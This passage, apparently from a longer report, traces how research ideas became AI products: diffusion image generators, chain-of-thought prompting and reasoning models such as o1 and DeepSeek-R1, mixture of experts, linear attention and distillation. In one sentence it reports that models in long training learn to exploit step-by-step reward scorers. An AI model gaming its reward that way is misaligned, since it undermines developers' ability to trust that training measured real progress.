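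Yang Song told Quanta Magazine that he did not know about diffusion models until Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after Song's own paper came out. The paper discusses the 2015 method, so Song may have added that passage in a revision.

Ho and colleagues combined the two lines of work and cut the FID on CIFAR-10 to 3.17. They used a better network, trained it to predict the noise, and simplified the loss. The original loss heavily weighted steps with barely visible noise, while the simplified one weights all steps equally, so harder cases count for more in training. The same model trained with the original loss scored 13.51. On larger photographs, their model still scored worse than the best adversarial networks.

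In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) closed that gap. They tested many changes to the network's design and added classifier guidance. In this method, a separate network, trained to recognise objects in noisy images, calculates how to make the picture look more like a chosen category, such as a corgi, and the program adjusts each step in that direction. On ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, guidance improved the FID from 10.94 to 4.59. BigGAN-deep, the leading adversarial network, scored 6.95, so the diffusion model beat it only with guidance. Stronger guidance made the images more typical of their category but less varied.

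| Paper | Test | FID | Best comparable adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2015 | CIFAR-10 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Song and Ermon, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 25.32 | 21.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2020 | Bedrooms, 256 × 256 | 4.90 | 2.65 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021 | Bedrooms, 256 × 256 | 1.90 | 2.35 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021 | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 4.59 | 6.95 |

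The two figures for the rival on bedrooms belong to the same network, StyleGAN. Dhariwal and Nichol recalculated its score with their own code.

### Score matching as an earlier start

Song and Ermon trained their network with a variant of score matching, which the statistician Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005. The score and the noise are almost the same thing:

score = −noise / √(1 − a)

In the pixel example, the network's guess gives a score of 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. The score is positive, so making the pixel lighter would make the image more probable.

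2015 is a better starting date for the idea than 2005, which makes the engineering lag seven years instead of 17. Hyvärinen's original method, from 2005, required too much computation for deep networks and large images. In 2011 Pascal Vincent showed that a network could learn the score by removing noise, which avoided the part that required the most computation, but this was still not enough to generate pictures. When Song and Ermon tried a single, low level of noise, they did not get reasonable images, because the network had not learned the score for the unlikely images that the program passes through as it turns noise into a picture. The method needed many levels of noise, which Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had in 2015. In *Diffusion models*, Wojtowytsch (2026) traces the theoretical foundations back to the 1980s, but nobody could have built an image generator from those alone.

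### From a category to a sentence

Dhariwal and Nichol's model could generate a corgi because "Pembroke Welsh corgi" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but a public product had to accept any sentence. In 2021, Jonathan Ho, Tim Salimans and several other teams showed how to guide diffusion with information from a language model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) did this with the transformer's attention formula. The queries come from the image and the keys and values from the text, so each part of the picture can use the words most relevant to it.

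These models also needed captioned images, and many images on the web already have a caption or description. OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, on 400 million of these image-text pairs and announced it in January 2021. LAION, a German non-profit, released an open list of about 400 million pairs that year and one of more than five billion in 2022. The captions were often inaccurate, but there were enough to cover far more subjects than ImageNet.

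The other obstacle was the amount of computation required. According to Rombach and colleagues, training the best diffusion models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre GPU. Generating 50,000 images took about five days on a newer A100, or nearly nine seconds per image. Much of this computation went into details too fine for people to notice.

Latent diffusion works on compressed images. An encoder network shrinks the picture, the diffusion model adds and removes noise in the compressed version, and a decoder restores the full size. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, an image of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64, with one sixty-fourth as many positions. The diffusion model runs many times per image and the decoder only once, so shrinking the diffusion model's input saves a lot of computation. The encoder and decoder need training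 only once, and other diffusion models can reuse them.

### The launches of 2022

| Product | Launch | Access |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, from OpenAI | April 2022 | Selected users, then everyone from September |
| Midjourney | July 2022 | Open test through the chat service Discord |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Free to download |

OpenAI reported in September 2022 that more than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2 and creating over two million images a day. Comparable figures for Stable Diffusion are hard to establish because people could run it on their own computers without an account. Midjourney has published few technical details, but *The Physical Process That Powers a New Type of Generative AI* in Nautilus and *The Physics of AI Art* in Analytics India Magazine both describe its software as diffusion-based.

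DALL-E 2 came out 85 months after the first diffusion paper, 22 months after Ho and colleagues' paper, and 11 months after Dhariwal and Nichol's. The lag is slightly shorter if free programs count as products, since by late 2021 artists were making pictures with software built on Dhariwal and Nichol's published code. Stable Diffusion, which uses latent diffusion, came out eight months after Rombach and colleagues described the technique. Once diffusion models produced good pictures, engineers turned them into products about as quickly as Google had done with neural translation after its revival.

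### Why the idea waited four years

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published their code with their paper, so other researchers could have tried it in 2015. In 2017 two groups followed similar ideas and trained networks to turn noise into images gradually, but according to Song and Ermon, the resulting images also tended to be blurry. "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting", Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine about his paper.

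Researchers were more excited about generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced a year earlier in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. Training each against the other improves both, and the finished generator makes an image in a single run. However, GANs were hard to train and could get stuck producing a narrow range of images, such as only dogs after training on many kinds of animals.

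Published scores show that GANs had better results than diffusion models until 2020. The evidence that they drew researchers away from diffusion is weaker. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that GANs led partly because researchers had heavily explored and refined GAN designs, and the gains they made by redesigning the diffusion network support this. But no one seems to have asked researchers of the period why they chose GANs.

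Slow sampling is a weaker explanation, because researchers adopted diffusion models once the images were good, even though sampling was still slow. Quanta Magazine and Song and Ermon both mention that the early method was slow, which may have discouraged people while the images were poor. But the model by Ho and colleagues still took 1,000 steps, and needed 300 seconds to make 128 images of 256 × 256 pixels on a machine similar to eight V100 GPUs. Researchers worked on making it faster after they had adopted it. Dhariwal and Nichol could match BigGAN-deep with 25 steps, but their model was still slower than a GAN.

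The best-documented cause of the delay is the poor quality of the early images. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality samples. Ho later told Quanta Magazine that he knew he needed "great-looking samples" to get attention. He and Sohl-Dickstein were both recalling their own work, but the timing supports their accounts, since interest grew quickly after the 2020 results.

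Researchers could probably have improved the pictures sooner. Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model in 10.6 hours on that same machine. Even if the GPUs of 2015 were 20 times slower, eight of them would have finished in about nine days, which many university laboratories could have managed. Some parts of the network were newer, including attention layers and a 2018 technique for keeping its internal values in a stable range, so a 2015 version might have done somewhat worse. The simplified loss, which made a large difference, needed no new hardware. For small images, the delay was mostly because few people were trying to improve the method. Computing power mattered more for the large, text-guided models of 2021 and 2022.

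### Use since 2022

Diffusion spread from still images to other kinds of data. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video generation, protein design and weather forecasting among the uses of diffusion. OpenAI's video generator Sora, announced in 2024, was a diffusion model that used a transformer to remove the noise. Quanta Magazine (2025) called diffusion the backbone of DALL-E, Imagen (Google's image generator) and Stable Diffusion, but it is no longer the only image generation method in wide use. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E as ChatGPT's default image generator with a model that produces images piece by piece, much as an LLM produces text.

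## From chain-of-thought prompting to reasoning models, 2022 to 2025

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out its working before it answers. In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that large LLMs solved many more maths problems when their prompts contained worked examples. OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1-preview, to ChatGPT users 32 months later, in September 2024. That is about half the time from the transformer's publication to ChatGPT's release. However, Google started using BERT, a transformer model, in its search engine only 28 months after the transformer was published.

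### Chain-of-thought prompting

A chain of thought is a series of written steps that lead to an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to produce one by changing only the prompt. One of their examples asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys two cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives this question and the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought prompt also gives the working:

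- Roger starts with 5 balls.
- Two cans of 3 balls make 2 × 3 = 6.
- 5 + 6 = 11, so the answer is 11.

Both prompts end with a new question, about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The team wrote eight such examples and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take two to eight steps. A revised version of the paper gives these scores:

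| Model | Parameters | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, from Google | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The best earlier system, a version of GPT-3 trained on this kind of problem, had scored 55%. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, which made their answers worse. Wei and colleagues estimated that models needed about 100 billion parameters to benefit from a chain of thought, although it had already tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. On problems that needed only one step, the largest GPT-3 model did slightly worse with a chain of thought.

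A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more steps gives it more computation for a hard problem. To test whether the extra computation alone explained the gains, Wei and colleagues had Google's LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer. It solved 6.4% of the GSM8K problems with dots, 6.5% with an ordinary prompt and 14.3% with a chain of thought, so the content of the steps mattered. The steps also had to come before the answer, since writing them afterward didn't help.

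Researchers were already training models to write out intermediate steps before 2022. Wei and colleagues credit Wang Ling's team with pioneering the approach for maths word problems in 2017, using a network trained from scratch. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K, a set of maths word problems with written solutions, and trained GPT-3 on it. The same year Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", which let them add ten-digit numbers and work out what short programs would print. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that Nye's team used scratchpads in prompts as well as in training. Wei's team showed that a few handwritten examples could replace thousands of training solutions across many kinds of problem. That result would not have been possible much before 2020, when GPT-3 became the first published model of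 the necessary size.

### Training on the model's own reasoning

Two months later, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned chains of thought into training data. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes steps and an answer for each question in a large set.
2. The program discards every attempt with a wrong answer.
3. For the questions it failed, the model gets the right answer as a hint and tries to write steps that lead to it.
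4. The program trains a fresh copy of the original model on all the successful attempts, without the hints, and uses that copy in the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% after this training. It scored 60% when trained to give answers directly, and a trained model 30 times larger scored 73%. The program checked only the answers, so some bad reasoning that reached the right choice by luck must have passed. The method failed with GPT-2 even on arithmetic, because the model produced too few correct attempts to learn from.

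Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that STaR approximates policy gradient learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AlphaGo's designers had also used policy gradient learning. The core of the training method behind later reasoning models was therefore published by March 2022. A later variant, V-STaR, also learned from the wrong attempts by training a second model to recognise them. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this improved accuracy by 4% to 17% on common maths and programming tests.

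Another approach was process supervision, which rewards each correct step instead of only the final answer. In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People had labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems, and the team trained a model on these labels to estimate the chance that each step was right. They multiplied the chances to score a whole solution, so one doubtful step could lower the score sharply. For example, three steps with chances of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.3 score only 0.28. When the model was used to select from many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers.

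### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI disclosed little about the training beyond the use of large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. It reported that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent reasoning before each answer. Its charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times as much computation.

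The main test was the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing model, solved 9% or 12% of the problems (OpenAI published both figures). With one attempt per problem, o1-preview solved 45% and the full o1 solved 74%. But on some writing tasks, OpenAI's raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o. OpenAI released o1-preview in ChatGPT the same day, but held back the full model until December while making it easier to use.

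### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model in January 2025, along with its weights and an account of how it was trained. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any examples of human reasoning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, an LLM pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and repeated this loop:

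1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program scores every answer by fixed rules. A maths answer must match the known one, and computer code must pass a set of tests. There is also a reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer.
3. The program compares each answer's score with the others for the same question.
4. It changes the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move from an earlier version.

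The comparison in step 3 gives the method its name, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the model writes four answers and only one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.6. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have received only 0.6, so a rare success changes the model more than a routine one. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

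Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer. It also began to recheck its work, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had trained it directly to do this, but the base model's training data included a great deal of mathematics and some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, so it may have included similar reasoning.

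R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 training examples, three-quarters of which showed reasoning that reached a correct answer. A second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and safety, completed the training.

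The revised paper gives these scores for the finished model. The Codeforces figure is the share of human competitors the model outperforms on that programming contest site.

| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, maths | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, programming | 23.6% | 58.7% | 96.6% | 80.4% | 96.3% |
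| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 38.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 43.2% | 49.2% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, but V3 received ordinary tuning, so the difference in their performance mostly reflects R1's training for reasoning. R1's gain over V3 was much smaller on software repair than on contest problems. DeepSeek attributed this to slow software tests, which had kept it from using much reinforcement learning on such tasks.

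DeepSeek trained R1 without a model that scored individual reasoning steps, because it had found that models learn to exploit such scorers during long training. R1 therefore did not need process supervision, though the method may have mattered more at OpenAI, where Lightman went on to work on o1.

### Where the 32 months went

OpenAI has not published a timetable for o1. A commentator's page, *o1* (2024), estimates that training ran from February to June 2024. If so, the 32 months consisted of about 25 months of research, four of training and three of preparation for release. The training dates are an outsider's guess, and research and training overlap because researchers test ideas with smaller training runs. Reuters reported in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve school-level maths problems, which is consistent with the estimate.

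DeepSeek's figures are firmer. R1-Zero took 198 hours to train on 512 GPUs and R1 took about 80 hours on the same machines, less than two weeks in total. Including the work of preparing examples, they used 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 to rent. That is about 5% of the 2.8 million GPU-hours DeepSeek had reported for training V3. These totals for R1-Zero and R1 exclude salaries and earlier experiments. Unless OpenAI's runs were very different, most of the 32 months went into working out what to train. DeepSeek's work took longer than the four months between o1-preview and R1, because its researchers had already published GRPO in February 2024.

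The start date matters less here than in the older cases, unless one goes back to 2017.

| Starting point | Date | Months to o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps for word problems | May 2017 | 88 |
| Scratchpads | November 2021 | 34 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | 32 |
| STaR | March 2022 | 30 |
| Step-by-step verification | May 2023 | 16 |

Chain-of-thought prompting needed almost no engineering, since anyone with access to GPT-3 could use it as soon as they read the paper. STaR is the closest precedent for o1 and R1, which were trained to reason rather than just prompted to.

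### What was already in place

The most important requirement was a strong base model. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving each question would get at least one right answer in 16 attempts 93% of the time. At 0.1%, it would do so less than 2% of the time, and nearly all the computation would be wasted. DeepSeek's researchers also credit pretraining with supplying plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

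The learning methods were old by the field's standards. OpenAI had tuned InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method from 2017. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO saves computation by using the average reward of a group of answers instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison on maths problems, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so the newer method was easier to use but probably not essential.

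Problems with checkable answers were also plentiful. DeepSeek's training set included 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Many came from existing exams and contests. The company left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

Finally, OpenAI already had ChatGPT, so it could offer o1-preview to a huge number of people on the day it announced the model, without building a new product or finding customers. An idea that needed new hardware, or one that required training a model on answers that could not be checked automatically, would lack some of these advantages.

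### Breakthrough or extension

The case for a breakthrough rests on the size of the gain and how OpenAI and DeepSeek achieved it. R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold without a larger model and with little extra training compute. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called o1 a new paradigm because giving a model more time, instead of making it larger, could improve its answers. The investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote in its introduction to *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that many laboratories had long hoped to combine LLMs with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaGo.

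Every major component had a predecessor, however. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes chain-of-thought prompting as an extension of GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. In a discussion archived as *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), Jason Rute compared o1 on the day of its release to existing theorem-proving programs, which already combined search with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may also mainly make existing abilities more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that base models given hundreds of attempts per problem could solve at least as many problems as their reasoning versions. Other researchers have disputed this for longer training runs.

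Rewarding a model for its own successful reasoning was a new idea about training LLMs, but it kept the transformer, pretraining and most of the existing software. The interval of 30 to 32 months is therefore a reasonable precedent if AGI needs another addition to LLMs, but a much weaker one if AGI needs an idea that replaces LLMs.

### Reasoning models in late 2026

OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its programming interface and marked o1 as deprecated, but leading chatbots now commonly use models that can reason at length before answering. Reasoning models have also largely overcome their early weakness on visual puzzles. In 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on such puzzles, found that o1 models achieved only modest scores on its ARC-AGI test. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the same version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's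 *Claude Opus 5*. Better base models and other changes contributed to this improvement, along with training for reasoning.

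## Old ideas that returned, and ideas still waiting

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an LLM with 2.8 trillion parameters. Two of its main components go back to work published in 1991. One is mixture of experts, which lets the model use only a small share of its parameters for each token. The other is linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and closely resembles the fast-weight networks of the early 1990s. Distillation, which companies use to make small models from large ones, dates from 2006, or from 1991 on one disputed account.

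### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts combines several small networks, called experts, with a gating network that sets how much each expert contributes to the answer. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) used this design to keep different parts of a task from interfering with one another. In an ordinary network, learning one kind of example changes weights that other kinds depend on. Earlier mixtures had the same problem because training corrected only the combined output, so each expert had to make up for the others' errors. Jacobs and colleagues scored each expert's answer separately, and the experts specialised.

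"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" (1991) tested mixtures of four or eight experts on telling four vowels apart. The mixtures got 90% of the test examples right, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but needed only about half as many passes through the training data. Every expert ran on every training example, so the mixtures did not save computation by leaving experts out.

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues used the idea to make a model much larger without making it much slower. They put a layer of up to thousands of experts inside an LSTM language model and ran only the few with the highest gating scores. If four experts score 3, 2, 1 and 0 for a word, and the program runs only the top two, softmax turns the scores of 3 and 2 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is then 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27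 times the second's.

Splitting the work among experts caused two engineering problems. GPUs are efficient only when they process many examples together, and each expert received very few. If a machine handles 1,024 words at a time and uses 4 of 256 experts for each word, an expert gets 16 words on average. The team pooled the words from all the machines, so 32 machines would give each expert 512. The gating network also tended to choose the same few experts, which then trained faster and were chosen even more often. The team fixed this by penalising uneven use and adding some random noise to the gating scores.

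The model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) than ordinary models that used about the same computation per word. It also slightly beat the best published model after the same number of passes through the data, using 6% as much computation per word.

Researchers studied mixtures throughout the intervening years, and in 2013 David Eigen and colleagues used them as layers within a deep network. Shazeer and colleagues cited the 1991 paper, and Hinton was an author of both. The delay was probably due more to a lack of need than to the idea being forgotten. Skipping most of a model is worthwhile only if running the whole model takes too much computation and there is enough data to train it. Shazeer and colleagues noted that earlier attempts to switch parts of a network on and off had used at most 600,000 images.

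YouTube was using a mixture of experts to rank recommended videos by 2019. Mistral released Mixtral, an LLM that runs only two of its eight experts in each layer, in December 2023, and DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has a similar design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model uses 104 billion parameters for each token, just under 4% of its total. The model site hfviewer (2026) lists 16 of the model's 896 experts as active. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training would take about 27 times as much compute if the model used every parameter for every token.

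### Fast weights and linear attention

A network's weights normally stay fixed after training. A fast-weight network has a second set of weights that changes with every input and acts as a short-term memory. Researchers proposed versions of this in the 1980s. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) describes Schmidhuber's 1991 system as the first in which one network learned by gradient descent (small weight changes that reduce the error) to program another's fast weights.

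One version of the system stores pairs of what researchers now call keys and values. With M for the memory, k for a key, v for its value and q for a query, the rules are:

- to store: M ← M + v × kᵀ
- to read: output = M × q

Suppose the program stores 10 under the key (1, 0) and 4 under the key (0, 1). M is then (10, 4), and the query (0.8, 0.2) returns 10 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 8.8. Attention without softmax gets the same result by doing the steps in a different order. It first compares the query with each key, which gives 0.8 and 0.2, then uses those numbers to weight 10 and 4.

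The order of the calculation affects how much computation it takes. Ordinary attention compares every word with every other, but M stays the same size however long the text is. With M, the computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, so researchers call the method linear attention. Linear attention has to remove or approximate softmax, which prevents this reordering.

The disadvantage is that M can hold only as many separate associations as there are numbers in a key. If the program now stores 6 under (1, 0), M becomes (16, 4), and reading that key returns 16, a mixture of the old value and the new one. Schlag and colleagues reduced this problem with the delta rule, an error-correction method from 1960. The program reads the current value first and stores only a fraction β of the difference:

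M ← M + β × (v − M × k) × kᵀ

With β = 1, the difference is 6 − 10 = −4, so M becomes (6, 4) and the key returns 6.

Linear attention was partly a rediscovery. Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues derived it in 2020 by simplifying the transformer, and Schlag and colleagues set out the full connection to the 1991 equations a year later. But some leading researchers knew of the link before the transformer existed. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Jimmy Ba and colleagues, including Hinton, with showing in 2016 that attention without normalisation is equivalent to the fast weights of the 1990s.

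The modern versions needed several additions to the 1991 method: a separately learned query, the delta rule, gates that let old content fade, and algorithms that process text in chunks to suit GPUs.

State-space models reached a similar design from the equations that control engineers use to describe changing systems. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the best-known one, Mamba, in December 2023. Its basic rule is

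h(now) = A × h(before) + B × input

Here h is the memory, A sets how much of it to keep, and B sets how much of the input to add. In Mamba both A and B depend on the input, much as an LSTM's gates do. But an LSTM's gates also depend on the network's previous output, so the LSTM has to process a text one step at a time. Mamba can be trained in parallel because its A and B don't have that dependence. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) write Mamba and delta-rule attention as versions of one formula that differ mainly in the form of A.

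*SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear among the models that have adopted linear attention. It counts the second version of Mamba as a form of linear attention. These models are hybrids that keep some ordinary, or full, attention. Kimi K3, for example, has 69 layers with linear attention and 24 with full attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such models the linear layers help to construct the query and full attention looks up the answer. Companies have not settled on the approach, however. MiniMax went back to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025.

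### Distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted a small model with the accuracy of an ensemble, which combines hundreds or thousands of models. Ensembles were too slow or too big for some uses, such as search engines and hearing aids. They used an ensemble to label extra examples and trained one small model on them.

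Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the student more information. A teacher that recognises a dog also gives small probabilities to wrong answers, and a higher one for "cat" than for "car" shows which categories are alike. These probabilities are often too close to zero to affect training, so the team divided the teacher's scores by a "temperature" T before applying softmax. With scores of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for car, the probabilities are:

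| Temperature | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 49% | 33% | 18% |

On handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors and a smaller network trained normally made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained on the teacher's probabilities. The team also tested the method on a slightly outdated version of the speech model in Android voice search. Averaging ten such models cut the word error rate from 10.9% to 10.7%, and a single model trained with the method matched that.

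Hinton and colleagues credited the 2006 work with pioneering the approach. They suspected that a "conceptual block" had discouraged others, because people identified a model's knowledge with its particular weights and so found it hard to see how a different model could have the same knowledge. Demand probably mattered too. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, a conference rejected the 2015 paper and Vinyals moved on to other topics, but many researchers turned to distillation as models became more expensive to run.

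By late 2017, Google Assistant used a voice generator trained by a form of distillation. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, followed in 2019, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon now offer distillation as a service. DeepSeek used training examples produced with R1 to train smaller models to reason.

### The disputes over credit

Schmidhuber has argued for years that the field credits the wrong people. In a June 2026 essay, summarised in akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*, he traces linear transformers, distillation, residual connections and adversarial networks to his group's work in Munich in 1990 and 1991.

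Schmidhuber's claim about linear attention can be checked algebraically, and it holds. His description of fast weights as the first kind of transformer is less accurate, because the 2017 design used softmax and combined attention with other components. His *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions* (1991) described collapsing a hierarchy of networks into a single one. This is a plausible ancestor of distillation, although he was trying to make long sequences easier to learn, while the 2006 and 2015 papers were about making models take less computation to run. Hinton and colleagues cited the 2006 paper in 2015 but not Schmidhuber's.

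The claim about GANs is harder to settle. Schmidhuber's 1990 system also set two networks against each other, but one predicted the consequences of the other's actions, whereas Goodfellow's discriminator distinguishes real images from generated ones. Schmidhuber interrupted Goodfellow's session at a 2016 conference to make his case. Analytics India Magazine reports that researchers generally sided with Goodfellow.

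Yann LeCun told the magazine that Schmidhuber wants all the credit to go to whoever has "the germ of an idea", when making it work on real problems is often the hard part. Schmidhuber replied through Analytics India Magazine that publication dates settle priority, and that Einstein did not build GPS. He accepts that people who popularise an idea deserve credit for that. In 2020, after Schmidhuber objected to the wording of a prize for Hinton, Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation and had not known of the earlier inventors when he first published, according to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020).

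Much of this argument is about which milestone deserves the credit. Schmidhuber emphasises the first statement of an idea, and LeCun emphasises demonstrations and products. Their choice also changes the measured lag:

| Idea | First statement | First product | Engineering lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2019 at the latest, YouTube | At most 28 years |
| Large mixtures that run only a few experts | 2017 | 2023 at the latest, Mixtral | At most 6 years |
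| Fast weights | 1991 | 2025 at the latest, MiniMax-01 | At most 34 years |
| Linear attention derived from the transformer | 2020 | 2025 at the latest, MiniMax-01 | At most 5 years |
| Distillation | 2006 | 2017 at the latest, Google Assistant | At most 11 years |
| Distillation with a temperature | 2015 | 2017 at the latest, Google Assistant | At most 2 years |

Starting distillation at Schmidhuber's 1991 work would make its lag up to 26 years.

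### Ideas that have not reached wide use

Other ideas attracted similar hopes and are still waiting, and leaving them out would make past delays look shorter than they were.

Hinton and two colleagues proposed capsules in 2011. A capsule is a group of units that represents an object's position, angle and size as well as whether it is present. Capsules for an eye and a mouth each predict where the face should be, and if the predictions agree, the network detects a face. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton reported an error rate of 0.25% on handwritten digits, and their network separated overlapping digits well. But on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 its error rate was 10.6%, while the best convolutional networks were below 4%. Capsules also ran poorly on existing hardware. Hinton moved on to a related proposal, GLOM, in 2021, and most of the remaining work on capsules is academic.

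Spiking networks imitate the brain more closely than standard neural networks do, because their units send brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. A unit with a threshold of 1 that receives three pulses of 0.4 in quick succession reaches 1.2, fires and resets. Chips that run these networks can save energy because a unit does little work when no pulses arrive. Wolfgang Maass analysed them as a "third generation" of neural networks in 1997, though models of spiking neurons are much older. Backpropagation cannot train them directly, because a unit that either fires or doesn't has no useful slope, so researchers now substitute a smooth curve during the backward pass. Intel built a system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons in 2024. Companies such as BrainChip and Innatera sell spiking chips for sensors and other small devices, but spiking networks are not widely used.

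Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka at DeepMind introduced the neural Turing machine in 2014. It was a neural network with a separate memory that it could read, erase and write to, and it learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting. In 2016, a successor planned routes on a map of the London Underground. These systems were slow and hard to train, and researchers mostly turned to transformers, which also look up information by comparing queries with stored content.

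| Idea | First statement | Age in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | 2011 | 15 years | Mostly abandoned, with some academic work |
| Spiking networks | 1997 or earlier | At least 29 years | Still pursued, with specialist products |
| Neural Turing machines | 2014 | 12 years | Mostly abandoned as a complete design |

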